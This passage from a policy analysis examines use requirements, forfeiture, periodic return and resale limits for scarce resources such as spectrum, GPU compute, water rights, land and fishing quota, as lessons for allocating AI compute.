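In 2025 the FCC opened inquiries into EchoStar's licences. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, was convinced that the company wasn't putting its spectrum to good use. EchoStar says he told it to sell or face losing the licences, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EchoStar, AT&T Close $23 Billion Spectrum Sale* (2026). EchoStar agreed to sell spectrum to AT&T for $23 billion and to SpaceX for $19.6 billion. According to Forrester's *FCC approves EchoStar’s spectrum sale to SpaceX/AT&T* (2026), AT&T would get about 50 megahertz (MHz) and SpaceX about 65 MHz. Megahertz measure the width of a frequency band, and a wider band can carry more data.

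The FCC approved both sales in May 2026. It required EchoStar to set aside $2.4 billion in case the company lost lawsuits over its contracts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Approves EchoStar Spectrum Sales, With Escrow Requirement* (2026). DISH's network subsidiary had argued that the forced sale excused it from paying rent on mobile towers, and the tower companies were suing.

On 30 June that subsidiary and DISH's satellite television business filed for bankruptcy (Jewett, 2026, *Dish Satellite TV and Wireless Businesses File for Chapter 11 Bankruptcy*). In July a judge ended DISH's commitment to run a national network, according to Law360's *Dish Freed From 5G Network Commitment*. The AT&T sale closed later that month, and the SpaceX sale is due to close in 2027.

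EchoStar still sells phone plans under the Boost Mobile brand, but they now run largely on AT&T's network. Boost lost 182,000 customers in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as many as analysts expected, leaving it with nearly 7.2 million (Neenan, 2026, in *EchoStar Wireless Losses Worse Than Expected*).

Enforcing the use requirement clearly moved some spectrum to a larger holder, AT&T, which is one of the three biggest US carriers. SpaceX, which bought more than half of the megahertz, is also a very large company, but it is new to mobile spectrum.

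The HHI gives a way to weigh the two sales together. Treat the 115 MHz as EchoStar's whole holding, assume SpaceX had none before, and call AT&T's earlier holding A. The squared holdings of the three companies are:

Before: A² + 115²

After: (A + 50)² + 65²

Change: 100 × (A − 65)

The index rises if AT&T already had more than 65 MHz, which it almost certainly did. Ownership of US mobile spectrum will therefore be somewhat more concentrated once both sales are complete. If SpaceX had bought everything, the index would not have changed.

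Competition could still increase if SpaceX makes better use of the spectrum than EchoStar did. In October 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy another national block of spectrum, which would help its satellite signals pass through walls. The deal still needed the FCC's approval. Sriram reports in *SpaceX takes aim at US wireless carriers with spectrum acquisition* that shares in AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile fell by more than 6.5% after the news.

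AT&T's chief executive, John Stankey, played down the threat. He said a network that works well indoors takes years and huge investment to build, and that AT&T's spectrum position had "never been stronger" (Asianet Newsable's *AT&T CEO Says SpaceX’s Low-Band Spectrum Isn’t Cause to 'Over-Rotate'*). He has an obvious reason to say so, but EchoStar's history supports his point that building a network is hard.

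The FCC defended the sales by arguing that EchoStar had failed to become a fourth national operator and that unused spectrum should go to its best use, according to PhoneArena's *FCC delivers a win for wireless subscribers*. AT&T was already leasing and using one of the two bands it bought, and mobile speeds rose by up to 80% in some places. But AT&T had no equipment for the other band, and Stankey had said deployment would take years. The FCC responded by giving AT&T its own build-out deadlines.

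This outcome came largely from how the FCC enforced the requirement. EchoStar could choose its buyers and sell at market prices, so only very rich companies could buy. If the FCC had revoked the licences instead, it could have reissued them in smaller blocks and reserved some for small companies, though EchoStar would probably have challenged the revocation in court. A government that owns its chips can take them back and choose the next recipient itself.

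### Microsoft's rule on idle chips

Private companies impose use requirements too. In April 2026 The Information reported that Microsoft and other cloud providers were diverting GPUs to their own teams and bigger customers, leaving small firms to compete for the rest. Wallstreetcn's *算力 “阶级森严”* (2026) describes that reporting in detail.

The report described a "use it or lose it" policy for Microsoft customers who pay as they go. Microsoft tracks how busy these customers' GPUs are and may withdraw access if servers sit idle for even a few hours. The policy also applies to start-ups that use free credits from Microsoft.

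Microsoft had also begun to require customers who wanted Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to rent at least 1,000 of them for a year. The image-generation start-up Krea had paid $2.80 an hour for each Blackwell chip on one contract and $3.70 on its next. At those prices, the minimum order would cost:

1,000 × 8,760 hours × $2.80 = $24.5 million

1,000 × 8,760 hours × $3.70 = $32.4 million

Even the lower figure is well above the $14 million that Collide, another start-up in the report, raised in its first big funding round.

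Microsoft has a reasonable case for taking back idle chips during a shortage. One smaller provider, Lightning AI, had about 40,000 GPUs online and orders for roughly 400,000. But Microsoft gives priority to its 1,000 or so largest customers, so chips taken from a small user may well go to a much larger one. It isn't clear from the accounts how many customers have lost access or who got their chips.

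A few hours is also a very short period over which to judge whether a holder is using its chips. A small team that finishes a training run at 6 p.m. and studies the results the next morning leaves its chips idle for 15 hours. It could release them overnight and stop paying, but might then wait weeks to get them back. The team therefore has good reason to keep some job running all night, which costs nothing extra because it pays for the chips by the hour whether or not it uses them.

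The reports mention no such idle check for customers with 1,000-chip contracts. Those customers pay whether or not they use the chips, but a rich company may accept that cost to secure capacity for later. Exame (2026) reports Cast AI's estimate that 95% of the GPU capacity at thousands of organisations is idle, partly because they buy more than they need for fear of losing access. Cast AI sells software that reduces this waste, so it benefits from a high estimate. If the estimate is even roughly right, a use requirement that covered long contracts could free a lot of capacity.

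### Why a fixed threshold favours large holders

A large company can nearly always find something for its chips to do. It can serve more customers, repeat experiments or let a low-priority job run overnight. None of this counts as cheating, even if the work is worth very little. A small laboratory works in bursts and has fewer projects to fill the gaps. This may partly explain why the share of chips in use at Korean universities was only about half that at large companies.

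Part of the gap would remain even if everyone worked in the same way. Suppose a programme takes back the chips of any holder whose utilisation falls below 70% in a calendar month. A laboratory has 16 chips and one team, which keeps them fully busy for four months out of five and leaves them idle in the other. A firm has 1,600 chips and 100 such teams, with 16 chips each. The teams take turns being idle, 20 in any month, so the firm's utilisation stays at 80% and it keeps its chips. The laboratory's utilisation falls to 0% in its idle month, so it loses its chips.

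| Month | Laboratory | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80% |
| 2 | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | 100% | 80% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% |
| 5 | 100% | 80% |
| Average | 80% | 80% |

The laboratory loses all its chips in the fourth month. The firm has 320 idle chips in the same month, 20 times as many as the laboratory ever had, but keeps its whole allocation.

The firm doesn't even have to plan its idle months. Suppose instead that each team, independently of the others, has an 80% chance of being fully busy in a given month and is otherwise idle. The laboratory's chance of failing at least once in a year is:

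1 − 0.8¹² = 93%

The firm fails only if fewer than 70 of its 100 teams are busy. The chance of that is about 0.6% in any month, or 7% over a year.

One reply is that a programme can average use over a longer period. Another is that it can set a lower threshold for small holders. The same assumptions give a rough idea of how much each would help:

| Rule | Laboratory's chance of losing its chips within a year | Firm's chance |
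|---|---|---|
| 70% every month | 93% | 7% |
| 50% every month for the laboratory, 70% for the firm | 93% | 7% |
| 70% on average over the year | 21% | Almost 0% |
| 50% on average over the year for the laboratory, 70% for the firm | 0.4% | Almost 0% |

Lowering the monthly threshold doesn't help this laboratory, because its use in an idle month is 0%, which fails any threshold. Averaging use over a year greatly reduces the risk, and combining this with a lower threshold almost removes it. Real laboratories are rarely fully busy or completely idle, so a lower monthly threshold would help some of them.

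The longer the averaging period, the longer it takes to recover idle chips. Under a 70% annual average, a holder that keeps its chips fully busy until mid-September can leave them idle for the rest of the year and still pass. That is a long time for hardware that ages within years. An annual average also can't work for Korea's rolling call, whose allocations last less than a year. A three-month average might be a compromise for allocations of about a year, although a laboratory that spent more than one month in three on preparation could still fail.

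American regulators once proposed use thresholds that rose with the number of slots an airline held: 90% for airlines with ten or more slots in an hour, 80% for those with five to nine, and 65% for those with four or fewer. They later settled on 90% for everyone. According to Federal Trade Commission staff, they dropped the tiered thresholds because airlines opposed them and they would have been harder to comply with and administer.

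Thresholds of this kind also reward holders for appearing smaller than they are. The firm with 1,600 chips could register its teams as separate companies to claim the lowest threshold, so the programme would need to apply its test of common control before assigning thresholds.

Korea's open call compares recipients' use with their own plans instead of applying a single threshold. A laboratory could say at the start that its chips will be idle in the fourth month, and the programme could lend them to someone else for that month. This suits irregular work much better than a fixed percentage. But applicants have an incentive to promise very little use, so the experts who score applications would need to reward plans that make good use of the chips and reject those that book far more capacity than the project needs.

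## Return and forfeiture of unused allocations

Korea's open call can take chips back from a recipient that doesn't use them enough. But a programme can also recover capacity without judging how the holder used it. There are three ways to get an allocation back:

- Expiry ends all or part of it on a date set in advance.
- Forfeiture happens only if the holder misses a condition, usually a use requirement.
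- A periodic return makes every holder give back a set fraction at regular intervals, even if it was using everything.

| | Who decides | Notice | Who gets the capacity next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Nobody, once the terms are set | The whole term | Whoever wins the next round, often the same holder |
| Forfeiture | An official or a court, after measuring use | Usually a warning, sometimes only weeks ahead | Whoever officials choose, or the next in line |
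| Periodic return | Nobody, once the fraction is set | The holder knows from the start | Whoever the reissue rule names |

Expiry is the simplest to run because an official only has to check the date. On a cluster at Argonne National Laboratory, unused time lapses at the end of each quarter, according to LCRC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Allocations & Renewals*. Forfeiture requires a finding about what the holder did, which the holder can fight for years, as Cloud Innovation has done against AFRINIC.

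### How US supercomputer centres withdraw time

NERSC, the US Department of Energy's computing centre in Berkeley, was already taking back unused time in 2005. It gives each project a budget of hours for the year, and many projects start late. On 1 April 2024, only 27% of projects were on pace to use at least 90% of their initial award of GPU time by the end of the year, according to NERSC's *Allocation Reductions*. Another 7.3% had already used that much. If the slow projects all tried to catch up in the last few months, the queues would be so long that many couldn't finish.

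Two other programmes, INCITE and ALCC, publish fixed schedules. INCITE gives very large awards at Argonne and Oak Ridge National Laboratories. ALCC is a separate Department of Energy programme whose year starts in July.

| Programme | Date | Share of allocation used | Share of unused balance withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | 1 May | Under 10% | Up to 30% |
| | | 10–15% | Up to 15% |
| | 1 September | Under 10% | Up to 75% |
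| | | 10–33% | Up to 50% |
| | | 33–50% | Up to 33% |
| ALCC | 1 November 2026 | Under 10% | 25% |
| | | 10–25% | 15% |
| | 1 March 2027 | Under 25% | 50% |
| | | 25–50% | 25% |

The Argonne (ALCF) and Oak Ridge (OLCF) computing facilities list the same forfeiture percentages for INCITE projects. In OLCF's example, a project with 1,000,000 core-hours that has used 50,000 by 1 May forfeits 30% of the remaining 950,000, or 285,000. ALCF's *Pullback Policy* describes these percentages as maximums, and ALCF decides each case after talking to the lead researchers.

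ASCR, the department's office for advanced computing, introduced the ALCC schedule for the 2026 allocation year and sets it out in *Allocation Reduction Information*. Argonne lists another ALCC rule, under which a project must use half its allocation within seven months or lose the shortfall. The new schedule presumably replaces that rule.

NERSC changes its percentages every year and measures each project against its own plan. In April 2024 it withdrew half of the gap between planned and actual use, as NERSC explained at the time. A project with 1,000 node-hours (hours on one server) that planned to use 250 in the first quarter but used only 50 lost:

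0.5 × (250 − 50) = 100 node-hours

According to NERSC's notice to projects, the rule applied separately to GPUs and CPUs, so heavy use of one couldn't make up for idle time on the other. NLR, another Department of Energy laboratory, also compares use with the plan, but it counts the whole year to date, according to its *Resource Allocation Reductions*. A project can therefore make up for a slow first quarter in the second.

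NERSC used to cut underused allocations more heavily. In June 2005, a project that had used less than 10% of its time lost half of what remained (Verdier 2005, *redistribution of underutilzed allocations June 7*). By spring 2021, the largest cut was 20%, and it applied only to projects that had used 5% or less (Bagwell 2021, *AY 2021 First Allocation reductions completed*).

ASCR emails lead researchers two weeks before cutting a project's allocation. They must request any exemption a week before the cut, so they have one week to write the request. New NERSC projects are exempt from cuts for 60 days. In September 2025, NERSC (2025) told one project that was using its allocation slowly that it was "a great time to run more jobs" and reminded it that it could lose time.

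The rules specify what a project loses in much more detail than who gains. NERSC returns forfeited time to the reserve of the project's research programme, whose managers redistribute it at their discretion. A project that lost time can ask for more. *Considering Time in Designing Large-Scale Systems for Scientific Computing* (2015), an interview study, suggests that heavy users benefit from this. One scientist in the study had requested 15 million hours, received 12 million and ended the year with the full 15 million.

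### When wasting time pays

Fixed thresholds can make it worthwhile to run useless jobs. Suppose an ALCC project has 1,000,000 hours and has used none of them by 1 November. It loses 25% and keeps 750,000. If it first wastes just over 100,000 hours, it crosses the 10% threshold and loses only 15% of the rest:

900,000 × 0.85 = 765,000

The project wastes a tenth of its allocation and ends up with 15,000 more hours than if it had done nothing. Other users lose the time the useless jobs took.

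Under NERSC's 2024 formula, a project loses by wasting hours to avoid a cut. Each wasted hour reduces the cut by half an hour but uses up an hour of the project's budget, so the project is half an hour worse off. The same is true of any rule that withdraws a fixed fraction of the shortfall, as long as the fraction is below 100%.

This is only true within one year, because a project may also worry that low use will reduce its next award. Alexander Austregesilo, a physicist at Jefferson Lab, told colleagues that their project had received 50,000 node-hours at NERSC for 2026, much less than it had asked for. It had used only 86,000 of its 200,000 node-hours in 2025, largely because the team had made its software more efficient. In *NERSC AY 2026 DOE Mission Science Allocation Award*, Austregesilo (2025) assumed that the low use was part of the reason for the smaller award. He also thought 50,000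 would nearly be enough, so the cut may have been reasonable. But if users come to believe that efficiency will reduce their future awards, they have less reason to improve their code.

### Why users ask for more than they need

Users often overstate their needs because they expect to receive less than they request. Another scientist in the 2015 interviews asked for the 62 million hours the project needed and got 50 million. "We should have asked for 75 million hours," the scientist said. With the same proportional cut, a request for 75 million would have yielded about 60.5 million, close to what the project needed.

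The same thing happens with individual jobs. A user has to state in advance how long a job will run, and the scheduler, the software that decides which jobs go first, may kill a job that runs over. Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *FAIR-Compute*, a report on sharing the UK's research computers, model the user's choice roughly as:

expected benefit = value of the finished job − cost of waiting − any penalty

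Requesting more time for a job makes the scheduler less likely to kill it, but usually means a longer wait. A user who doesn't know how long the job will take can therefore overstate the time as insurance, without intending to deceive. Overstating is more attractive if the penalty is small, and most centres charge for what users reserve rather than what they use.

In *FAIR-Compute*, a set of slides from February, Zachariadis (2026) blames such padding for artificial scarcity and idle machines. However, the project's evidence on users' motives is limited to interviews with seven organisations and a survey with ten responses, mostly from people who run or support computing facilities. The team also didn't simulate strategic requests.

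Measurements leave little doubt that users' requests are inaccurate. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, recorded ten days of activity on a Princeton University cluster with 319 GPUs. Only about a fifth of the 7,399 jobs had a requested time within a factor of two of their run time. Users requested too much time for some jobs and too little for others, and 34% of jobs reached their time limit. Users also request too much memory. On a German cluster, more than half of jobs used less than 50% of the memory requested, according to *Enabling users to work sustainably on shared institute computing resources* (2026).

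Making users forfeit idle GPUs would have recovered very little on Princeton's cluster, where jobs that left their GPUs completely idle took up only 2.8% of the reserved time. The GPUs were only 29% busy overall, even though jobs that needed several of them waited a median of two days. Most of the unused capacity was in jobs that used a small part of each GPU, which a rule against idle GPUs would not cover.

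DICC's *Resource Utilization & Fairshare Policies* (2026) lets staff at the University of Malaya cancel a job that uses less than 10% of its resources for a third of its run time. This frees capacity within hours, but it can cancel a job that spends its first few hours preparing data.

Operators can also share unused capacity without taking an allocation away. According to *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (2026), a French physics centre lets jobs together reserve about 30% more memory than the centre has, because users rarely need all they request. If they do, the centre stops the excess jobs and resumes them later.

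Zachariadis and colleagues recommend comparing what users requested with what they consumed, and counting persistent overstatement against them in later allocations. Penalties would rise gradually, users could appeal, and newcomers would get a grace period. DiRAC, a British supercomputing service for physicists and astronomers, already reviews small allocations if their use falls below 50% and large ones if it falls below 80%. The higher threshold for large allocations partly offsets the advantage large holders have in keeping their chips busy.

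### Water rights in the western United States

States in the American West have applied forfeiture to water rights for over a century. A farmer there traditionally gets a right to river water by diverting it and putting it to beneficial use, such as irrigation, and can lose the right by not using the water. In a shortage, the holders of the oldest rights get water first.

The period is five successive years in Idaho, Washington and Wyoming, and seven in Utah. In Colorado, ten years of non-use create a rebuttable presumption that the owner has abandoned the right. State engineers there list apparently abandoned rights every ten years, and owners can contest the list in court.

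States seldom enforce these rules strictly. To prove forfeiture, someone has to show, often from patchy records, that the owner didn't use the water for years. Many reasons for non-use, such as drought, are valid excuses. Under a five-year rule, an owner can also keep the right by irrigating once every five years. The people with most reason to bring a case are often neighbours with newer rights, who would get more water if an older right lapsed.

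Even a rarely enforced forfeiture rule can change behaviour, because a senior water right may be worth more than the crop. An owner who could manage with less water may keep irrigating a poor hayfield just to have a record of use. This should not preserve the right, since the law protects beneficial use and not waste. But the field looks much like any other, so the practice is hard to detect and its frequency is hard to measure.

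Several states have responded by letting owners stop using their water without losing the right to it. Idaho, for instance, doesn't count years toward forfeiture if the owner has placed the right in the state's water bank, which rents the water to others. A compute programme could likewise guarantee that a laboratory gets back any chips it gives up for an idle month.

Compute programmes would need far shorter forfeiture periods than water law, because five years is most of an AI chip's assumed useful life. Reissue also works differently in water law. On a river where people already have rights to all the water, a lapsed right usually gives more water to existing users, in order of seniority, and none to newcomers.

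### A model of return and reissue

Simple arithmetic with invented numbers shows how much depends on who gets the returned capacity. Ten holders start with 10% each of a fixed pool of compute. One of them, the leader, grows 20% per period relative to the rest. If its share is s, growth changes it to:

1.2s / (1 + 0.2s)

Without any return, the leader has 41% after ten periods and 81% after twenty, and its share keeps rising towards 100%.

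Now suppose that at the end of each period every holder returns a fraction f of its allocation, and the programme divides the total equally among all ten. In the first period, with f = 10%, the leader grows from 10% to 11.8% of the pool, returns 1.2 points, gets 1 point back and ends with 11.6%. The bigger it becomes, the more it returns, but it always gets the same amount back. Its share stops growing when:

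s = (1 − f) × 1.2s / (1 + 0.2s) + f/10

| Fraction every holder returns | Leader's long-run share | Long-run HHI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Approaches 100% | Approaches 1 |
| 5% | 74% | 0.55 |
| 10% | 51% | 0.29 |
| 15% | 34% | 0.16 |
| 20% | 24% | 0.12 |
| 25% | 19% | 0.11 |

A small return slows the leader's growth but still lets it take most of the pool. A return of 25% more than offsets the leader's 20% growth advantage and keeps the HHI close to 0.10, the value for ten equal holders.

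Suppose instead that holders return only unused capacity, and that the leader uses its whole allocation while the other nine each leave 10% idle. The leader then forfeits nothing, so the rule no longer restrains it. If all ten share the forfeited capacity equally, the rule helps the leader, because the leader receives a tenth of what its rivals lose.

| Who returns capacity | Who receives it | Leader's share after ten periods | Leader's long-run share |
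|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody | 41% | Approaches 100% |
| Every holder returns 10% | The nine smaller holders equally | 17% | 40% |
| Every holder returns 10% | All ten equally | 27% | 51% |
| Every holder returns 10% | Each in proportion to its size | 41% | Approaches 100% |
| The nine smaller holders forfeit 10% | All ten equally | 51% | Approaches 100% |
| The nine smaller holders forfeit 10% | The leader | 88% | Approaches 100% |

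The reissue rule therefore matters as much as the forfeiture. The same 10% return can keep the leader's share at 40% or have no effect, depending on who receives the capacity. If only unused capacity is returned and the leader leaves none idle, no reissue rule can reduce the leader's share below what it would have been without forfeiture. Giving all of that capacity to the nine smaller holders would only restore what they lost. Korea's ranking for idle chips, which favours recipients with the most chips in use, is closest to the last row of the table.

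*Mind Your Own Bandwidth*, a 2013 proposal for sharing home internet capacity, has households spend credits to use the network at busy times, then redistributes the spent credits. The paper proves that a household that spends very little can end up hoarding almost all the credits, so its scheme caps how many each household may hold. Recycling only spent credits therefore favours savers. A return rule that applies to everyone avoids this problem, as well as the advantage that heavy users gain when only unused credits are recycled.

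It also removes the reason to run useless jobs, because use doesn't affect what a holder returns. But it creates a new reason to use front holders. If the leader registers as five separate companies, it receives five of fourteen equal parts of the reissued capacity instead of one of ten. With a 25% return, its long-run share rises from 19% to 49%, unless the five companies are counted as one under a test of common control.

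### The cost to long projects

Periodic returns can interrupt work that needs the same chips for a long time. Suppose a team needs 128 chips for 12 weeks to train a model but has to return a quarter of them halfway through. The remaining work is 768 chip-weeks (128 × 6), which takes 96 chips another 8 weeks. The run then takes 14 weeks instead of 12, and may take longer if the team has to divide the model differently among fewer chips. Teams that can't count on keeping their chips may also avoid ambitious projects or struggle to hire engineers for them.

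Equal reissue reduces this problem for most holders. A holder of average size gets back as much as it returns, so the programme can leave that holder's chips where they are. Only holders above the average lose capacity overall.

Large holders may make the best use of compute. At the rates of use in Korea's state programmes, moving 100 chips from large companies to universities would reduce the number in use from about 81 to 42. Busy chips don't necessarily do valuable work, but a programme that reassigns capacity to teams that can't yet use it will waste some of it.

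A separate allocation route can protect long projects. The US National Center for Atmospheric Research reserves one for its staff's large projects lasting from one year to a few years, with up to 250,000 GPU-hours in total, according to NSF NCAR's *NCAR Strategic Computing (NSC) Submissions* (2026). A compute programme could similarly guarantee chips until a project's stated end date and collect the return only then. Such a guarantee would need a limit for each holder, because the largest holders are also the most likely to have long projects. If the leader in the model could exempt all its chips, it would again return nothing.

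When the pool is growing, a programme can reduce a large holder's share without taking chips from anyone. Suppose it starts with 1,000 chips, buys 250 more and divides the new ones equally among its ten holders. A holder that had 500 chips now has 525 of 1,250, so its share falls from 50% to 42%. Its share would also have fallen to 42% if the pool had stayed at 1,000 and every holder had returned 20% of its chips for equal reissue, but it would then have had only 420 chips. With the purchase, it keeps its original 500 and can finish its training run.

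## Limits on resale, leasing and pooling

Officials choose who gets spare compute if a programme reissues it, whereas resale leaves that choice to the holders. A laboratory with 1,000 spare GPU-hours might have only minor work for them, worth about $1 an hour, while a start-up has work worth $4 an hour. If the laboratory sells the hours at $3 each, it gains $2,000 and the start-up gains $1,000. The laboratory also has no reason to run useless jobs or hide its spare hours.

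Resale matters most to recipients who can't use compute themselves. A person with no technical training can do little with a GPU-hour but can use the $3 from selling it.

The drawback is that a few buyers can put back together what the programme divided. Suppose 100 holders have 1% each, which gives an HHI of 0.01. When a buyer with a share s buys another holder's 1%, the index rises by:

(s + 0.01)² − s² − 0.01² = 0.02s

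When a holder with 1% of the compute sells its whole share, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI, the sum of squared shares) rises by 0.0002 if the buyer has 1%, and by 0.01, fifty times as much, if the buyer has 50%. The seller may get the same price from either buyer, in which case it has no reason to prefer the smaller one. If one buyer reaches 60% and 40 other holders have 1% each, the HHI is 0.364.

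Since the first few sales do so little harm, a cap on what buyers may hold could prevent most of the concentration while still allowing trade. A total ban can hurt the people it is meant to protect. In southern California, the US government divided land in alternating blocks between the Agua Caliente tribe and a non-Indian owner. It restricted selling, mortgaging and leasing on the tribe's blocks, and very few people built houses there, while the other blocks filled up. After the government relaxed the restrictions in 1959, the number of homes on the tribe's land and their value caught up, according to research summarised in Turtle Talk's *Randall Akee on Checkerboarding and Coase*. A ban on trading compute would probably do less harm, because chips in a data centre, unlike bare land, are ready to use. But a start-up that can't borrow against its allocation or sublet part of it may still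 struggle to pay for engineers.

### How long a first allocation of land lasts

According to the Coase theorem, a resource that people can trade cheaply will end up with whoever values it most, regardless of who gets it first. If this were true of compute, resale would soon undo an equal division of chips. Two studies of American land have measured how long a first allocation lasts when resale is legal.

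In the first third of the 19th century, the state of Georgia gave away more than two-thirds of its territory in eight lotteries. This was land from which it expelled the Creek and the Cherokee. Surveyors divided the land into a grid of equal plots, and officials drew names from one barrel and plots from another. Winners didn't have to farm their land or live on it, and could sell it at once without seeing it.

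Plot sizes ranged from 40 to 490 acres across the lotteries. Bleakley and Ferrie (2012), in *Land Openings on the Georgia Frontier and the Coase Theorem*, used these differences to test whether the original division affected farm size. They compared farms on either side of the boundaries between lotteries, and compared the lottery area with neighbouring counties that had no lottery. Land close to a boundary is much the same on both sides, so differences in farm size there should come from the surveyors' grid.

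Fifty to 80 years later, farm sizes still matched the original plot sizes almost one for one. The effect then faded, but took 150 years to disappear. In one district of Thomas County, some of the original plots were 490 acres and others 250. After 34 years, about four in ten of each were still exactly their original size.

This evidence is about farm sizes, and the winners may have sold their land long before. Selling a whole plot was easy, but a farmer who wanted a plot and a half had to persuade a neighbour to split one. Weiman (2009), in *Peopling the Land by Lottery?*, found that large slaveholders used the land market to buy the best cotton land, often before they moved to the area, and pushed small farmers onto poorer soil. Equal access to good land therefore ended long before the grid of plots disappeared.

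It was also expensive. Bleakley and Ferrie estimate that badly sized farms reduced land values in the lottery area by about 20% in 1880.

Smith (2024), in *Land Concentration and Long-Run Development in the Frontier United States*, studied a case where the first allocation was more concentrated in some places than in others. The US government paid railway companies with alternate square miles of land along their routes. The companies sold this land with no limit on how much one person could buy. Settlers could claim land in the squares in between under the Homestead Act, but usually no more than 160 acres each. Surveyors had numbered the squares before anyone planned the railways, and the government gave the companies the odd-numbered ones, so the two kinds of square had almost identical soil and terrain.

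In one Nebraska county, 22% of the railway squares and none of the homestead squares first went to owners with more than 3,200 acres. Smith traced sales in another Nebraska county from 1882 to 1947. The average holding on railway squares there peaked at 2.2 times the average on homestead squares. The ratio took 65 years to fall to 1.1, even though nearly every property had changed hands at least once by 1920.

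The gap closed mainly because holdings on the homestead squares grew. Owners combined small properties far more often than they split large ones, partly because tractors let one family farm more land. The Homestead Act's limit thus kept ownership more dispersed for two generations, but the market eventually moved towards larger holdings.

Smith's results also cast doubt on whether resale moves land to whoever will use it best. Railway squares were still worth 4.5% less than homestead squares in 2017, and had 23% less invested in buildings and equipment. Smith attributes this to large owners who rented out their land for a share of the crop, which gave owners and tenants less reason to invest. Small farmers next door might have used the land better, but they found it harder to raise the money to buy it. A market moves an asset to whoever can pay the most, and small AI laboratories also find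 it harder to raise money.

Compute would probably change hands much faster than land did, because a buyer who wants 1,000 more GPU-hours can get them from any ten holders with 100 each on the same cluster. A farmer who wants a bigger farm needs the plot next door, whose owner may not want to move.

### Russia's vouchers

Russia's privatisation vouchers were about as easy to trade as compute credits would be. From October 1992, every Russian could pay 25 roubles for a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles and exchange it for shares in state companies. By the end of January 1993, 95% of people had collected theirs, according to a World Bank volume by people who had worked on the programme.

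Voucher holders could bid for shares, hand their vouchers to an investment fund or sell them for cash. The reformers allowed cash sales because poor people might need the money and a black market would have appeared anyway. They also wanted large shareholders to emerge, because they expected dispersed owners to have little influence over managers.

About 500 funds collected 23.2% of all vouchers, and the five largest funds got about 27% of those, according to Galbithink's *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation*. The five largest therefore had:

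0.232 × 0.27 = 6.3% of all vouchers

Five organisations acquired 6.3% of the vouchers in less than two years, before the vouchers expired in mid-1994. That share is much smaller than the 71% of AI compute that the top five owners have, but it represents the vouchers of roughly nine million people.

The funds gained little control over companies. They ended up with only 5.7% of the shares because they had to buy at open auctions, where prices were much higher than in the closed sales to managers and workers. More than 70% of state companies chose a privatisation option that let these insiders buy 51% of the voting shares before the public could bid. The price was 1.7 times the company's July 1992 book value. With inflation above 1,000% that year, insiders paid very little in real terms.

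In *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski surveyed 148 Russian voucher funds and found that they had little influence over the companies they invested in, mainly because managers dominated those companies. Later share sales probably strengthened the managers' position among insiders. In the survey, 54% of funds described workers as very or moderately active sellers of shares, but only 6% described managers that way (Galbithink, *Data on Share Sales to Russian Voucher Funds*).

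Control of Russian companies thus became concentrated both because buyers gathered what the public had received and because the rules of the first allocation gave insiders a majority. A resale ban would have stopped only the buyers. A compute programme that gave most of its chips to a few companies in the first round would likewise gain little from one.

The government capped the voucher funds at 20% of any one company's shares, but this put them at a disadvantage to other buyers, according to The Moscow Times' *Voucher Funds Lost in Sell-Off Shuffle*. A cap on compute resale has to cover every kind of buyer, or compute will concentrate among the uncapped ones.

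### Alaska Native shares

The United States tried a much stricter rule in Alaska, barring Alaska Natives from selling their shares in Native corporations for 20 years. The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 extinguished Native land claims in return for about 44 million acres and $962.5 million. Congress gave most of this to 12 regional corporations and some 200 village corporations. Alaska Natives alive at the time became their shareholders, usually with 100 shares each in a regional corporation.

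As the 1991 deadline approached, many shareholders feared that outsiders would buy the shares and get the land with them. Congress then extended the ban indefinitely but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. The regional corporations have kept the ban. Shareholders can leave their shares to heirs or give them to close relatives, but a non-Native heir generally gets no vote.

The ban has kept control of the corporations with Alaska Natives for more than half a century. But shareholders who need money have to wait for dividends, and those who think the managers are incompetent can't sell their shares. When Bering Straits Native Corporation filed for bankruptcy in 1986, its shareholders had never been able to sell. Alaska Natives born after 1971 also received no shares at first unless a relative passed some on, although Congress later allowed the corporations to issue new ones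 to them.

The ban on selling shares in Alaska Native corporations didn't stop outsiders from benefiting as subcontractors, who don't need to own shares. Companies owned by these corporations can win large federal contracts without competition, under a programme for disadvantaged businesses. In 2006 GAO warned that federal officials weren't properly monitoring how much of the work went to large subcontractors.

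### Halibut quota and the owner on board

Alaska's halibut fishery allows quota sales but restricts who can buy. Since 1995, boat owners who fished for halibut in the qualifying years have each held a percentage of the annual catch, which they can keep or sell. Most of this quota can go only to people who received some in the first allocation or who have worked at least 150 days on a commercial fishing crew. Caps limit how much each person may use, and the federal fisheries agency must approve every transfer.

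People who bought into the fishery must also be on board when the crew catches their fish. Like the residency rule for homesteads, this owner-on-board rule discourages absentee investors. It also largely prevents leasing.

An exception let the people and companies that received quota in the first allocation stay ashore and hire a skipper, as long as they owned part of the boat. Some met this condition with a nominal or very brief stake, so regulators later required them to own at least 20% of the boat for a year.

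The exception was meant to ease the transition to a fleet of working owners, but it also applied to quota that these first holders bought later. They could keep buying quota and pay others to fish it. This helped to delay the transition, because they competed for quota with young fishers who had to go to sea themselves. Regulators eventually barred first holders from using hired skippers for most quota bought after 12 February 2010, but the rule took effect only in late 2014.

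Buyers who were subject to the rule could also satisfy it as "walk-ons", riding on someone else's boat while its captain caught the fish and kept a large part of the proceeds. This is often sensible for a crew member who can't yet afford a boat, but it differs from a lease only in that the buyer is on board.

A compute programme could copy the rule by requiring the holder's own researchers to submit every job. The equivalent of a walk-on would be a researcher who logs in and starts a program that an outside developer wrote. This would take the researcher a few minutes, whereas a fisher has to spend days at sea, so the rule would be much weaker for compute.

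### Proposals for universal compute

Resale rules would matter even more under proposals to give everyone compute. *The Case for Universal Basic Computing Power* (Zhu, 2023) proposes giving everyone in the world free access to a set amount of compute for AI research and development. The compute would come with models, data and simple tools so that people without technical training could use it. Large cloud companies would supply much of the infrastructure at first.

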